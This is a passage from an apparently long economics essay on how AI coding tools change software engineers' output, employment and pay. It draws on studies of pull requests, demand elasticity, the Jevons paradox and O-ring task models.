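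It is less clear how much of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers who didn't in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. It may also have come from AI, for instance from automated reviewers that served the whole company, but the data can't show this.

Engineers don't seem to have met managers' targets for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. That is weaker evidence than it looks, since AI code is wordy, but splitting up work would normally make pull requests smaller. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests.

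The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. This is a crude test of quality, because engineers revert a change when it fails soon and obviously, and they usually deal with subtler faults by writing a fix. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell how many repaired old faults and how many repaired faults in the new AI-written code. They also had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

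The company kept up largely by having people review less. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests before, about 11 had no human review. There are now about 310, of which roughly 99 have none, about a ninefold increase. Human reviews also became less detailed, as the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent.

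### Reconciling the studies

The three studies seem to disagree. Output more than doubled in one company but barely rose across hundreds of firms. Much of the disagreement comes from what they counted. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which are an intermediate product, and had no data on completed features or projects. They say their checks don't show what the added code is worth. The company could have doubled its pull requests and still finished only slightly more of what its customers wanted.

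Data from the analytics vendor Faros AI suggest that this combination is common. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports that in a 2025 Faros study of more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks, and their reviews took 91 percent longer. The increase in pull requests is close to what He and colleagues found, and the increase in completed tasks is not far above the limit in Chen and Stratton. The data come from a vendor, and the teams may have differed in other ways, but they show that both results can occur in the same teams.

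The settings also differ. Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a firm adopting agents, averaged over everyone who works there. If half of a firm's engineers use agents and produce 50 percent more, the firm produces only 25 percent more. The company that doubled its pull requests put no limit on AI spending and pushed everyone to use the tools. It also had many new repositories, where adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44 percent. In repositories from before 2022, the rise was 12 percent and not statistically significant. He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, which seems right because most large firms have a lot of old code.

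Timing probably matters too, because the GitHub data end in December 2025 and much of the rise at this company came in the first months of 2026. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth in gains mainly to better models, because the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released a new model in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found instead that gains grew as each developer used AI more, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after new models came out. But very few developers were still working without AI by then, so the comparison with non-users is weak. If better models are the main cause, all three studies understate what firms can achieve in late 2026.

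The remaining difference is in review, which was a bottleneck for most of the firms in the Jellyfish data, while this company handed much of the checking to AI. That may solve the problem, or it may only delay it until someone has to repair or extend code that no colleague has read. The company's revert rate stayed flat over ten months, which is mildly encouraging but not enough to tell which is the case.

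### What limited pass-through means for engineers

The example of the ten-engineer firm assumed full pass-through, so a fivefold gain left work for only two engineers if the firm still wanted 100 features a year. If the tools instead multiply only the code by five, with θ at 0.5 and σ at 0.25, output rises by about 26 percent, and each engineer finishes between 12 and 13 features a year instead of 50. The firm then needs eight engineers to produce 100 features. To keep all ten busy, it has to want about 26 percent more features, compared with five times as many under full pass-through.

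Because only part of the extra code becomes finished software, one engineer with AI does not finish what a team used to finish. This weakens the first step of the pessimistic argument. The optimistic argument is weaker too, because if each engineer completes only a quarter more, software becomes only a little cheaper to make and buyers have less reason to order more of it.

The extra code also changes which hours of an engineer's week matter most. In the same formula, 10 percent more code or 10 percent more review would each have raised output by about 4.5 percent before AI. Once there is ten times as much code, another 10 percent of code raises output by about a hundredth of a percent, while another 10 percent of review raises it by almost 10 percent. Review time has become the scarce input, but how this affects engineers' pay depends on who else can do the review.

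*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 82 percent reported spending less time writing code. The paper finds a general shift from creating software to verifying it, and proposes the term "supervisory engineering work" for a new kind of task that has come with this shift.

The scarcity lasts only as long as people have to do the reviewing. If AI reviewers doubled the ten-engineer firm's review capacity, the same fivefold increase in code would raise output about 2.5 times instead of 1.26. A firm that wanted 100 features would then need five engineers instead of eight.

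## Whether buyers want enough extra software

When engineers produce more software, competition tends to lower its price. Whether they keep their jobs and pay then depends on how much more software customers buy at the lower price. The price elasticity of demand, written ε below, measures that response.

### From output per engineer to jobs and pay

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) sets out a calculation for the cloth industry that also works for software. Suppose *L* engineers each finish *A* units of software a year, each engineer's yearly pay, *w*, is the only cost, and competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a unit. Each unit then sells for *p* = *w*/*A*. If an engineer earns $150,000 a year, a feature costs $15,000 when the engineer finishes 10 a year and $3,000 when the engineer finishes 50.

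If the elasticity is constant, purchases are proportional to *p*^(−ε). Dividing purchases by output per engineer gives the number of engineers that the industry needs:

*L* ∝ (*w*/*A*)^(−ε) / *A* = *w*^(−ε) × *A*^(ε − 1)

If pay stays the same, employment therefore changes by a factor of *A*^(ε − 1). If the number of engineers stays the same instead, pay adjusts until buyers want everything the engineers make. Solving for *w* then shows that pay changes by a factor of *A*^((ε − 1)/ε).

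The table gives the results when output per engineer rises fivefold.

| Elasticity (ε) | Software bought, if pay is fixed | Engineers employed, if pay is fixed | Pay per engineer, if employment is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 times | 0.45 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 5 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11.18 times | 2.24 times | 1.71 times |

For the ten-engineer firm, the same formula gives an elasticity of 0 if demand stays at 100 features after the fivefold gain, 1 if it rises to 500, and about 1.43 if it rises to 1,000. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, Alex Imas illustrates zero elasticity with a calculator maker whose workers become ten times as productive while demand stays the same, so nine in ten lose their jobs.

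The last two columns show opposite extremes. Pay stays fixed if people can move freely between engineering and other work that pays as well, and employment stays fixed if nobody can enter or leave the profession. Most cases lie in between. If 1 percent more pay attracts 1 percent more engineers, a demand elasticity of 1.5 raises both pay and employment by about 38 percent, while a demand elasticity of 0.5 lowers both by about 42 percent.

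### What changes when the assumptions fail

The least realistic assumption is probably that engineers' pay is the only cost. Suppose their pay is half the cost of a piece of software, and the other half, for servers, sales and support, stays the same per unit. A fivefold rise in output per engineer then lowers the price by 40 percent instead of 80 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers buy 2.15 times as much software, but each engineer produces five times as much, so employment falls by 57 percent. The elasticity would have to be about 3.15 for all the engineers to keep their jobs.

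AI usage can also be a large cost. In the port of Bun, output per engineer rose almost 70 times, but the total cost fell by only about 60 percent because nearly all of that cost was AI usage. If all software were like that, employment would hold steady only if the elasticity of demand were about 4.4. An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough to protect jobs when the price falls by much less than the labour in each unit.

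The formula also assumes that competition makes sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers. If sellers keep their old prices, customers have no reason to buy more, so a fivefold gain in output per engineer leaves work for only a fifth of the engineers. If sellers keep a constant percentage margin, they still cut prices by 80 percent, and the results in the table hold. A company that writes software for its own use doesn't set a price, but lower costs still make more of its projects worthwhile.

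Demand can also rise because new technology improves a product as well as making it cheaper, or because buyers grow richer. If buyers want twice as much software at every price, the employment figures in the table double. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, 89 percent of the engineers would then still have work.

Finally, more demand for software creates engineering jobs only if making software still requires engineers. Bessen thinks machines have rarely replaced an occupation completely. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. But coding agents can do a much larger share of an engineer's job than the machines of that period could do of most jobs.

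### The Jevons paradox

The Jevons paradox follows from the same formula. Let *A* be the amount of work a steam engine gets from a ton of coal. Coal use is then proportional to *A*^(ε − 1), so more efficient engines raise total coal use only if the elasticity of demand for steam power is above 1. Jevons thought it was, and called it "a confusion of ideas" to expect efficiency to reduce coal use.

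Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has applied the Jevons paradox to jobs, with labour in the place of coal. He argues that as AI reduces the labour needed for a legal contract or a consulting report, clients will buy so many more of them that the professions grow. He calls this the "Jevons employment effect". His reasoning is sound if demand is elastic enough, but the paradox is not evidence that it is.

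People who apply the paradox to software often put code in the place of coal, arguing that the world will use more code as it becomes cheaper. Collie (2026), in *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, writes that he is sure of only one sentence in his essay: "When something becomes cheaper, the world makes more of it." The world almost certainly will use more code, but it may still need fewer engineers. If output per engineer rises fivefold, the world has to make more than five times as much software for engineers to gain jobs at the same pay. With an elasticity of 0.5, the amount of software more than doubles, but more than half of the engineering jobs still disappear.

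In *Jevons Inversion*, the blogger davidsj also objects that even if the amount of software engineering soars, people who have never worked as engineers may use AI tools to do much of the extra work.

The entrepreneur Jim Rutt points out in *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers* that coal use eventually levelled off and fell as oil, gas and renewables replaced it, so coal is not an entirely reassuring precedent either. Rutt expects software to do better because each new program creates a need for others. A company that builds a customer database soon wants reports, a mobile version, backups and a record of who has looked at what. These additions create work for engineers, but some, such as backups, are costs of owning the first program, and a buyer who foresees them has less reason to order it.

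### Why demand can be elastic at first and saturate later

An industry's elasticity can change, and Bessen offers a simple explanation of how. People have many possible uses for a product and value each use differently. A first set of clothes is worth a lot to someone who has none, while cloth curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. People buy for the uses that are worth more to them than the price. When the product is expensive, most uses are worth less than the price, and a small price cut brings in many buyers. Once it is cheap, most people already have what they want, so further cuts add few sales.

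If *F*(*p*) is the share of uses worth less than the price *p*, demand is 1 − *F*(*p*). With *f*(*p*) for the density of uses at that price, the elasticity is

ε = *p* × *f*(*p*) / (1 − *F*(*p*))

Suppose 100 businesses could each use one custom scheduling program, and the programs' values to them are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. At first, an engineer earning $80,000 a year takes a year to build each program. Output per engineer then doubles three times.

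| Price of a program | Businesses that buy | Elasticity at that price | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| $40,000 | 60 | 0.67 | 30 |
| $20,000 | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 90 | 0.11 | 11 |

The first doubling of output per engineer adds ten jobs, and the next two together remove nineteen. If output per engineer instead rose fivefold at once, the price would fall to $16,000, 84 businesses would buy, and about 17 engineers could do all the work. Employment would fall without rising first, even though demand started with an elasticity of 4. So a high elasticity today would not guarantee that engineers benefit from a very large rise in output.

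### Textiles, steel, cars and farms

Bessen fitted this model to about two centuries of data on American industries. In cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. On those figures, making the cloth took a little over three times as much labour at the end of the century as at the start. Lower prices were probably only part of the reason consumption rose, since the American population also grew and became richer.

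Later gains had the opposite effect. The part of the industry that wove broad cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Steelmakers went from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the same period. Imports explain some of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand. His estimates of the elasticity fell steeply in all three industries he studied:

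| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. He also assumed that the values people place on a product follow a lognormal distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. Under that assumption, demand is always elastic at high enough prices and inelastic at low enough ones. The shift from elastic to inelastic demand as prices fall therefore follows from the assumption, and the data determined only when the shift happened and how large it was. But the model reproduces the rise and fall of employment in all three industries quite well.

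Employment in cotton textiles soared while farming's share of the workforce shrank, even though productivity grew almost as fast in farming. Between the mid-nineteenth century and the early twentieth, output per worker grew by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year in corn, oats and wheat, and by 3 percent in cotton textiles. Narayanan and Kapoor say farming differs from software because people can eat only a little more than they already do. A 25 percent rise in calories was enough to cause an obesity epidemic, they write, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold.

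Even in a growing industry, the people who already work there may not get the new jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson point out, for example, that the factory workers who replaced Britain's handloom weavers were fewer and worse paid.

The speed of change also differs. At 3 percent a year, a fivefold rise in output per worker takes about 54 years, so most textile workers could finish their careers before demand was saturated. In 2019, Bessen expected demand for the services AI affects to change only slowly over the next ten or twenty years, but he warned that rapid cost reductions could saturate these markets. If AI raises output per engineer fivefold in a few years, demand for software could go from elastic to inelastic within a single career.

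### Bank tellers since 2010

People still cite bank tellers to argue that automation can preserve jobs. Fortune (2026) repeated the argument in August, again with figures that end in 2010, just before the number of tellers began to fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 tellers in 2025, about 38 percent fewer than the 550,000 in 2010, and projects a further 13 percent drop by 2035.

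The essayist David Oks, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily, blames the iPhone rather than the cash machine, because phones let customers deposit cheques and move money without visiting a branch. The Bureau of Labor Statistics supports this view by attributing the fall in branches to online banking. But it also expects better cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

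Cash machines increased demand for bank branches by making them cheaper to run, while phones gave customers a way to do without branches. AI has already had an effect similar to that of phones on some software companies. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Chegg, which helps students with homework, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Both laid off workers after AI reduced demand for what they sold. If people start asking AI systems directly for the results they want, they may stop buying some of the programs that used to produce those results, however cheap the programs become.

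Still, thirty years of stable employment is most of a working life, so a teller who was mid-career in 1985 had little reason to fear losing their job to the cash machine.

### The case for large unmet demand

Narayanan and Kapoor call demand for software highly price elastic and think it is nowhere near a ceiling, if it has one. Almost all office work can benefit from software, and people are using AI to make small, single-purpose tools that were never worth an engineer's time. A modern car runs roughly 100 million lines of code. The number of programmers in the US has grown from almost none around 1950 to millions, even as programming got easier.

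This history is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of price. Computers also became far cheaper over those decades, and the internet and smartphones arrived. Each would have increased demand for software even if programmers had become no more productive. The small tools are evidence of unmet demand, but many of the people who make them don't hire an engineer.

Better evidence would be buyers who start hiring engineers because each one can now do more. Rob Collie's consulting firm, P3 Adaptive, which has about 50 employees, is one example. For more than a decade it built data dashboards without any traditional software developers. It hired its first in January 2026 and a second in April, and Collie expects to hire a third this year. He says that a team of three developers was never worth the cost, but that it is now worth paying for one developer who can do the work of three.

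Suppose the work of three developers would bring in $300,000 a year. At $150,000 each, the team would cost $450,000, so the firm hires nobody. If one developer could do all of that work, the firm would earn $150,000 more than their salary. Collie assumes this threefold gain, but the median worker in METR's survey reported producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. At 1.5 times, the developer would bring in $150,000 and the firm would only break even.

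One firm can't show how common this is, and Collie's firm sells services built on Microsoft's data and AI products. He also expects large software companies to cut jobs before enough new buyers appear, so he thinks total developer employment will probably fall for a while before it recovers.

Collie's other precedent is less encouraging for engineers. He helped create Power BI, a Microsoft product that let ordinary office workers do analysis that once required specialists. He writes that the profession grew from thousands of people to millions and that the original specialists became busier than ever. But most of the new jobs went to people with less technical training, which is close to what davidsj predicts for software.

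Rutt describes what unmet demand might look like at a manufacturer with 50 employees. The company has a business-management system that everyone hates, and it runs the factory from spreadsheets and a whiteboard. If software cost a tenth as much, the company could order a program that reads data from the factory's machines, tracks waste by shift and operator, and detects falling quality before customers notice. Rutt expects similar unmet demand in hospitals, law firms, school districts and farm co-operatives.

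### The case for saturation

Rutt also gives one of the better reasons to doubt this. The manufacturer may have no one who can decide what the program should do, manage the project, or deal with the program when it breaks. In hospitals, regulation and resistance from staff make each project difficult even if the code is free. The price of the program is only part of the total cost to such buyers. If it is half, cutting the price by 80 percent lowers the total by only 40 percent, and demand responds much less than the price cut would suggest. Rutt believes that cost is still the main obstacle but calls this the weakest link in the argument.

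He suggests watching whether construction, farming, small manufacturers and local government start employing developers. That seems a better test than the total amount of code, because these buyers have had little custom software until now.

Angelo disagrees with Slok's forecast because most of the demand for professional work may already have been met, in which case AI will let fewer people do the same work. In Angelo's example, accounting software removed many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew, and the growth went to a smaller number of more highly qualified accountants. Slok's examples are law, consulting and finance, and a company's demand for audits may not reliably predict its demand for software. But the software industry could also grow without benefiting everyone who works in it.

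Limited attention could also hold demand back. If people have no spare time for another app, a new one mostly takes users from existing ones.

### More apps, but no more use

The app stores offer the most direct evidence on whether people use the extra software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* counted new applications in four large marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. On Google Play, monthly releases had long been declining but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

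Demirer and colleagues then added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play and Chrome, and ratings on Apple's store, which doesn't publish downloads. Total use was flat or falling in all three stores. The paper's summary reports this result for four marketplaces, but the researchers had no usage data for the fourth, SourceForge.

A growing share of new apps found almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. On Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

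The researchers consider two explanations. The extra apps may be poor, perhaps because AI speeds up writing an app more than it speeds up the testing and polishing that make people want it. Or the apps may be as good as earlier ones, but people have no more time than before to find and try them. The researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but in either case the extra apps have not yet created much extra demand.

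The paper also rules out the possibility that users benefit by switching to niche apps that suit them better, but the falling share of apps that find an audience doesn't establish that. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 percent, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. Some users may well have found something better, even though total use didn't grow.

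### What the app stores leave out

These results are a weak guide to the elasticity of demand. Many apps were free before AI, so their users saw no fall in price to respond to. Using an app also takes time, and AI has not given those users more of it. The study followed only new apps, so it would miss any extra use of existing apps that engineers improved with AI. It also covers little more than a year of coding agents, and new products often take longer than that to find customers.

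Most importantly, as the researchers acknowledge, the marketplaces contain almost none of the software that companies write for themselves or commission from others, such as a bank's payments system. If Rutt's manufacturer published its factory program, fewer than ten people might download it, and the study would count it among the apps that failed to attract users, even though the program could save the company more than it cost.

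Business software is a large part of the market for engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that most software engineers already work inside companies whose main business isn't software. Users' limited attention may matter less there, because a program that matches invoices or schedules deliveries can run without anyone looking at it. So the market for consumer apps could be close to saturation while demand for business software remains elastic.

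### The missing estimate

There seems to be no good direct estimate of the elasticity of demand for software. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, notes that supermarket scanner data has let researchers measure how a 5 percent price cut affects sales of canned tomatoes, but nobody has equivalent data for software engineering. According to The Argument, Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time.

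It is hard to measure how demand for software responds to its price, partly because software has no standard unit. Two features with the same description can differ tenfold in the work they need. Companies that build their own software also don't pay a market price for it. AI has changed the cost of software at the same time as it has changed demand, because many companies now want AI products that didn't exist in 2022. A rise in software spending could come from either change.

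A useful study might follow firms that ask contractors for quotes on custom software and measure how many projects they order as the quotes fall. It would need to include companies that had never asked for a quote before, because much of the unmet demand is supposed to come from them.

A single demand elasticity for all software could mislead by hiding differences between markets. Suppose that 100 engineers are divided equally between consumer apps, with an elasticity of 0.5, and business software, with an elasticity of 1.5. If output per engineer rises fivefold and pay stays the same, app makers need about 22 engineers and business software makers need about 112. Total employment rises by a third, but 28 of the 50 app engineers have to find work outside consumer apps.

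For now, not knowing the elasticity matters less than the table for a fivefold gain suggests. If five times as much code produces only 26 percent more finished software, as in the earlier example of a review bottleneck, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers employment by about 11 percent at fixed pay, and an elasticity of 1.5 raises it by about 12 percent. Changes of that size are hard to tell apart from ordinary ups and downs in hiring. If AI removes the bottleneck and finished output per engineer rises fivefold, the lower elasticity cuts employment by more than half and the higher one more than doubles it.

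## What happens to pay when AI takes over part of the job

AI takes over some of an engineer's tasks and leaves others, whereas the calculations so far treat the work as a single activity that becomes faster. The remaining tasks can become worth more. Amodei, who had warned of heavy job losses, made this more hopeful argument in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent, which can expand to fill their day. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans asks when the remaining work becomes a better job and when the job shrinks, so that fewer people do it.

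### Kremer's O-ring model

In 1986 the failure of one rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *The O-Ring Theory* (Kremer, 1993) applies the same idea to production. Making a product takes several tasks, and its value depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. If quality means the chance of getting a task right, ten tasks at 99 percent give about a 90 percent chance of a working product, while ten at 95 percent give only about 60 percent.

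Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, each task is worth more when the others go well. Suppose a payments feature takes five steps, and four of them have an 80 percent chance each of going right. An engineer who improves the fifth step from 80 to 90 percent raises the chance that the whole feature works by about 4 percentage points. If AI raises the success rate of each of the other four steps to 99 percent, the same improvement adds almost 10 points, so the engineer's skill is worth more than twice as much.

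*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes Autor on automation in general. He argues that machines that make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable raise "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

The model multiplies the quality of each task together, which is a strong assumption for software. A banking app that shows the wrong balance may be worthless, but an app with poor documentation still sells. The model therefore fits tasks like calculating balances much better than tasks like writing documentation.

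### How freed time raises output

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker whose time is limited. As Imas describes the set-up, the worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks, and each task's quality is *a* times the hours it gets. For any task, the firm can instead rent a machine of fixed quality θ at a cost of *r*, and the worker then spends no time on that task. When machines do *k* of the tasks, output is

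θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose the job consists of design, coding, testing and review, the worker has one unit of time, and *a* is 1. Without machines, each task gets a quarter of the time and has a quality of 0.25, so output is 0.25^4, or 1/256. If a machine with quality θ takes over coding, the worker can spend a third of the time on each of the other three tasks, and output becomes θ/27. Output therefore rises if θ is above 27/256, or about 0.105. A machine with a quality of 0.11 raises output slightly, even though it codes less than half as well as the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time to the remaining tasks the "focus" mechanism.

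The table continues the example with a better machine, which costs nothing and has a quality of 0.5 on the first three tasks it takes over. Output before automation counts as 1.

| Tasks the machine does | Quality the machine could reach on the last task | Output | Output lost if the worker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | can't do it | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | can't do it | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | can't do it | 16 | 16 |
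| 3 | can't do it | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 32 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 0 |

The last column sets an upper limit on what the employer will pay. As long as no machine can do the last task, the firm would lose all its output if the worker left, so labour income can rise under partial automation. If a machine can do that task half as well as a worker who gives it their full attention, the firm would lose only half its output. Once the machine's quality on the task passes about 0.97 of that worker's, the worker is worth less than before any automation.

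Output never falls as AI takes over more of the job. In the first four rows, the worker's productivity ceiling rises 32-fold, and it would rise the same way whether a machine that could do the last task arrived the next year or never. A rising ceiling is therefore consistent with both higher pay and a later collapse in pay, depending on whether AI can take over the last tasks.

The direction of these changes is more believable than their size. In the model, doubling the quality of all four tasks multiplies output by 16, and few real jobs work that way. Output in the model also rises without limit as the coding machine improves, whereas the estimated σ of 0.25 for software implies that the remaining human work soon constrains output.

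The table also assumes that the price of each unit of output stays the same. If every firm automates coding and the number of engineers doesn't change, pay instead follows the formula from the discussion of demand. A 4.7-fold rise in output then raises pay by 68 percent if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, but cuts it by 79 percent if the elasticity is 0.5.

### Automation in jumps

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve gradually. Suppose the worker in the example brings in $200,000 a year without machines, and renting a machine costs $280,000 a year per task. With a machine quality of 0.25, automating one task raises revenue to about $474,000. That leaves the firm $194,000 after rent, less than the $200,000 it would have without automation. Automating two tasks raises revenue to $800,000 and leaves $240,000 after rent.

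When quality rises from 0.24 to 0.25, the firm goes from automating no tasks to automating two. Automating the first task frees time that makes the second worth automating, so a forecast that considers each task separately would miss the jump. For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb argue that common indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers will lose their jobs when tasks depend on each other.

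Imas adds that a firm has a stronger reason to automate the last task in a job than the earlier ones. Suppose automating any one task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm keeps paying that person's salary, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who combine seven or eight. A reader of his essay concluded that office workers will become increasingly valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

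That may exaggerate how long firms will wait. In the four-task example, automating the early tasks raises output a lot, so the firm has a good reason to do it even though it saves no salary. Gans is also less sure what happens to pay if full automation becomes a credible threat. The worker's contribution may still be growing while the firm's alternative to employing them improves, so pay could rise or fall.

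### The same pattern across an economy

Models of whole economies produce a similar rise and fall in pay. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) considers an economy in which some tasks still need people. A group's pay per worker is then α*Y*/*l*, where *Y* is the economy's output, *l* is the number of workers in the group, and α is the share of tasks for which they remain a bottleneck. With *l* fixed, if α falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while output triples, pay rises by half. If α then falls to 0.05 while output doubles again, pay drops to half its original level. Once machines can do everything, a worker is worth only the computing power that their work saves, which stays the same however fast the economy grows.

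In the simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), total wages also rise at first, then peak and fall as automation spreads, while output keeps growing. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), Autor and Kausik estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries have not yet reached the peak, so further automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share of output.

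This is mildly reassuring for the average worker, but we can't infer much from it about software engineers. Average wages can keep rising while pay in one occupation peaks and then falls, as it did for handloom weavers.

### When freed time is worth less

The focus mechanism works only if engineers can turn the hours they save on coding into better design, testing and review. According to *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), workers in most models can shift effort freely between tasks, and very few models allow for limited flexibility within a job. In the four-task example, a coding machine with a quality of 0.11 cuts output by 56 percent, instead of raising it, if the worker can't use the freed time at all.

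Extra time may also bring diminishing returns, since a second day spent on a design usually improves it less than the first. If quality grows with the square root of time, output rises only if the machine codes at least 65 percent as well as the worker did, compared with 42 percent in the original example.

Engineers may not be moving their time from coding to other tasks. Most engineers in the survey by Vella and Blincoe said they spent less time writing code. But Chen and Stratton's answer in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, written for Jellyfish, is "Maybe Not". If engineers use the saved hours to produce more code, they spend no extra time on their other tasks.

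Real engineers are better at some tasks than others, which Gans and Goldfarb's model also leaves out. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers with different mixes of skills and find that changing the tasks in a job has large and uneven effects on earnings. Suppose one engineer codes at a quality of 2 and deals with customers at 0.5, while another does the reverse. If output is the product of the two qualities, each engineer produces 1. When a machine codes at 2 for everyone, the first engineer still produces 1, but the second produces 4. Two engineers with the same job title and salary can therefore end up with very different pay, and if the price of software falls, the first may earn less than before.

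### Evidence on concentrated exposure

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested whether moving effort to other tasks protects employment. They used the résumés of employees who built AI applications at each firm between 2010 and 2023 to learn what the applications did, then compared this with lists of the tasks in each occupation. For every occupation in each firm, they measured how exposed its tasks were to AI on average and how far that exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

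For example, if AI can do all of one task in a four-task job and none of the other three, average exposure is 25 percent and highly concentrated. If it can do a quarter of each task, the average is the same, but the worker has no unaffected task to shift time to. Hampole and colleagues contrast an automated system for filing expense reports, which frees people for the rest of their work, with a customer-service chatbot, which affects nearly everything an agent does.

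An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. An equal increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5 percent. An occupation one standard deviation above average on both measures would therefore lose roughly 7 percent of its share, about half the loss expected from exposure alone.

Firms don't adopt AI at random, so in a simple comparison, other differences between firms could look like effects of AI. To address this, the researchers used the fact that firms tend to recruit from the same universities year after year. When those universities start producing more AI graduates, AI becomes cheaper for the firm to adopt, for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firm would otherwise have grown. They combined this with how exposed the same occupation was to AI at other firms.

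Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining losses. The overall effect on employment was modest, but business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years.

These results support the idea that tasks unaffected by AI protect workers, but they are about employment rather than pay. They also largely predate generative AI, since the adoption data end in 2023. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with newer tools, but their balance could differ for software engineers. Coding agents help with more stages of the work than autocomplete did, so they raise average exposure and spread it over more of the job. Both changes reduce employment, according to these estimates.

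### Strong and weak bundles

The models so far assume that one person does all the tasks the machine leaves, but firms can reorganise who does what. The podcast Empiricrafting criticises the O-ring model on related grounds, arguing that it describes individual workers well but that substitution and reorganisation matter much more for the economy as a whole.

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, study when firms will break up a job. They model a job as a bundle of two tasks. AI can assist a worker with one task within the existing job, or do that task autonomously while a person does the other. The bundle is weak if separating the tasks is cheap, in which case AI takes over one task and the human job narrows. If separating them is expensive, the bundle is strong, and the worker uses AI but still provides the whole service and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

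The model predicts that even weakly bundled jobs decline only after demand becomes inelastic enough, as Noahpinion explains in *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*.

Garicano, in *The task is not the job*, names three things that hold tasks together:

- **Unpredictable demand.** A customer's routine question may turn out to be a difficult problem, so nobody can tell in advance whether to send it to a machine or a person. A manager at a Chinese customer-service firm said that switching constantly between the two would cost too much.
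- **Spillovers.** Doing one task can make a worker better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image.
- **Difficulty of measurement.** If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is hard to say who caused a mistake, and banks, regulators and clients want someone they can hold responsible.

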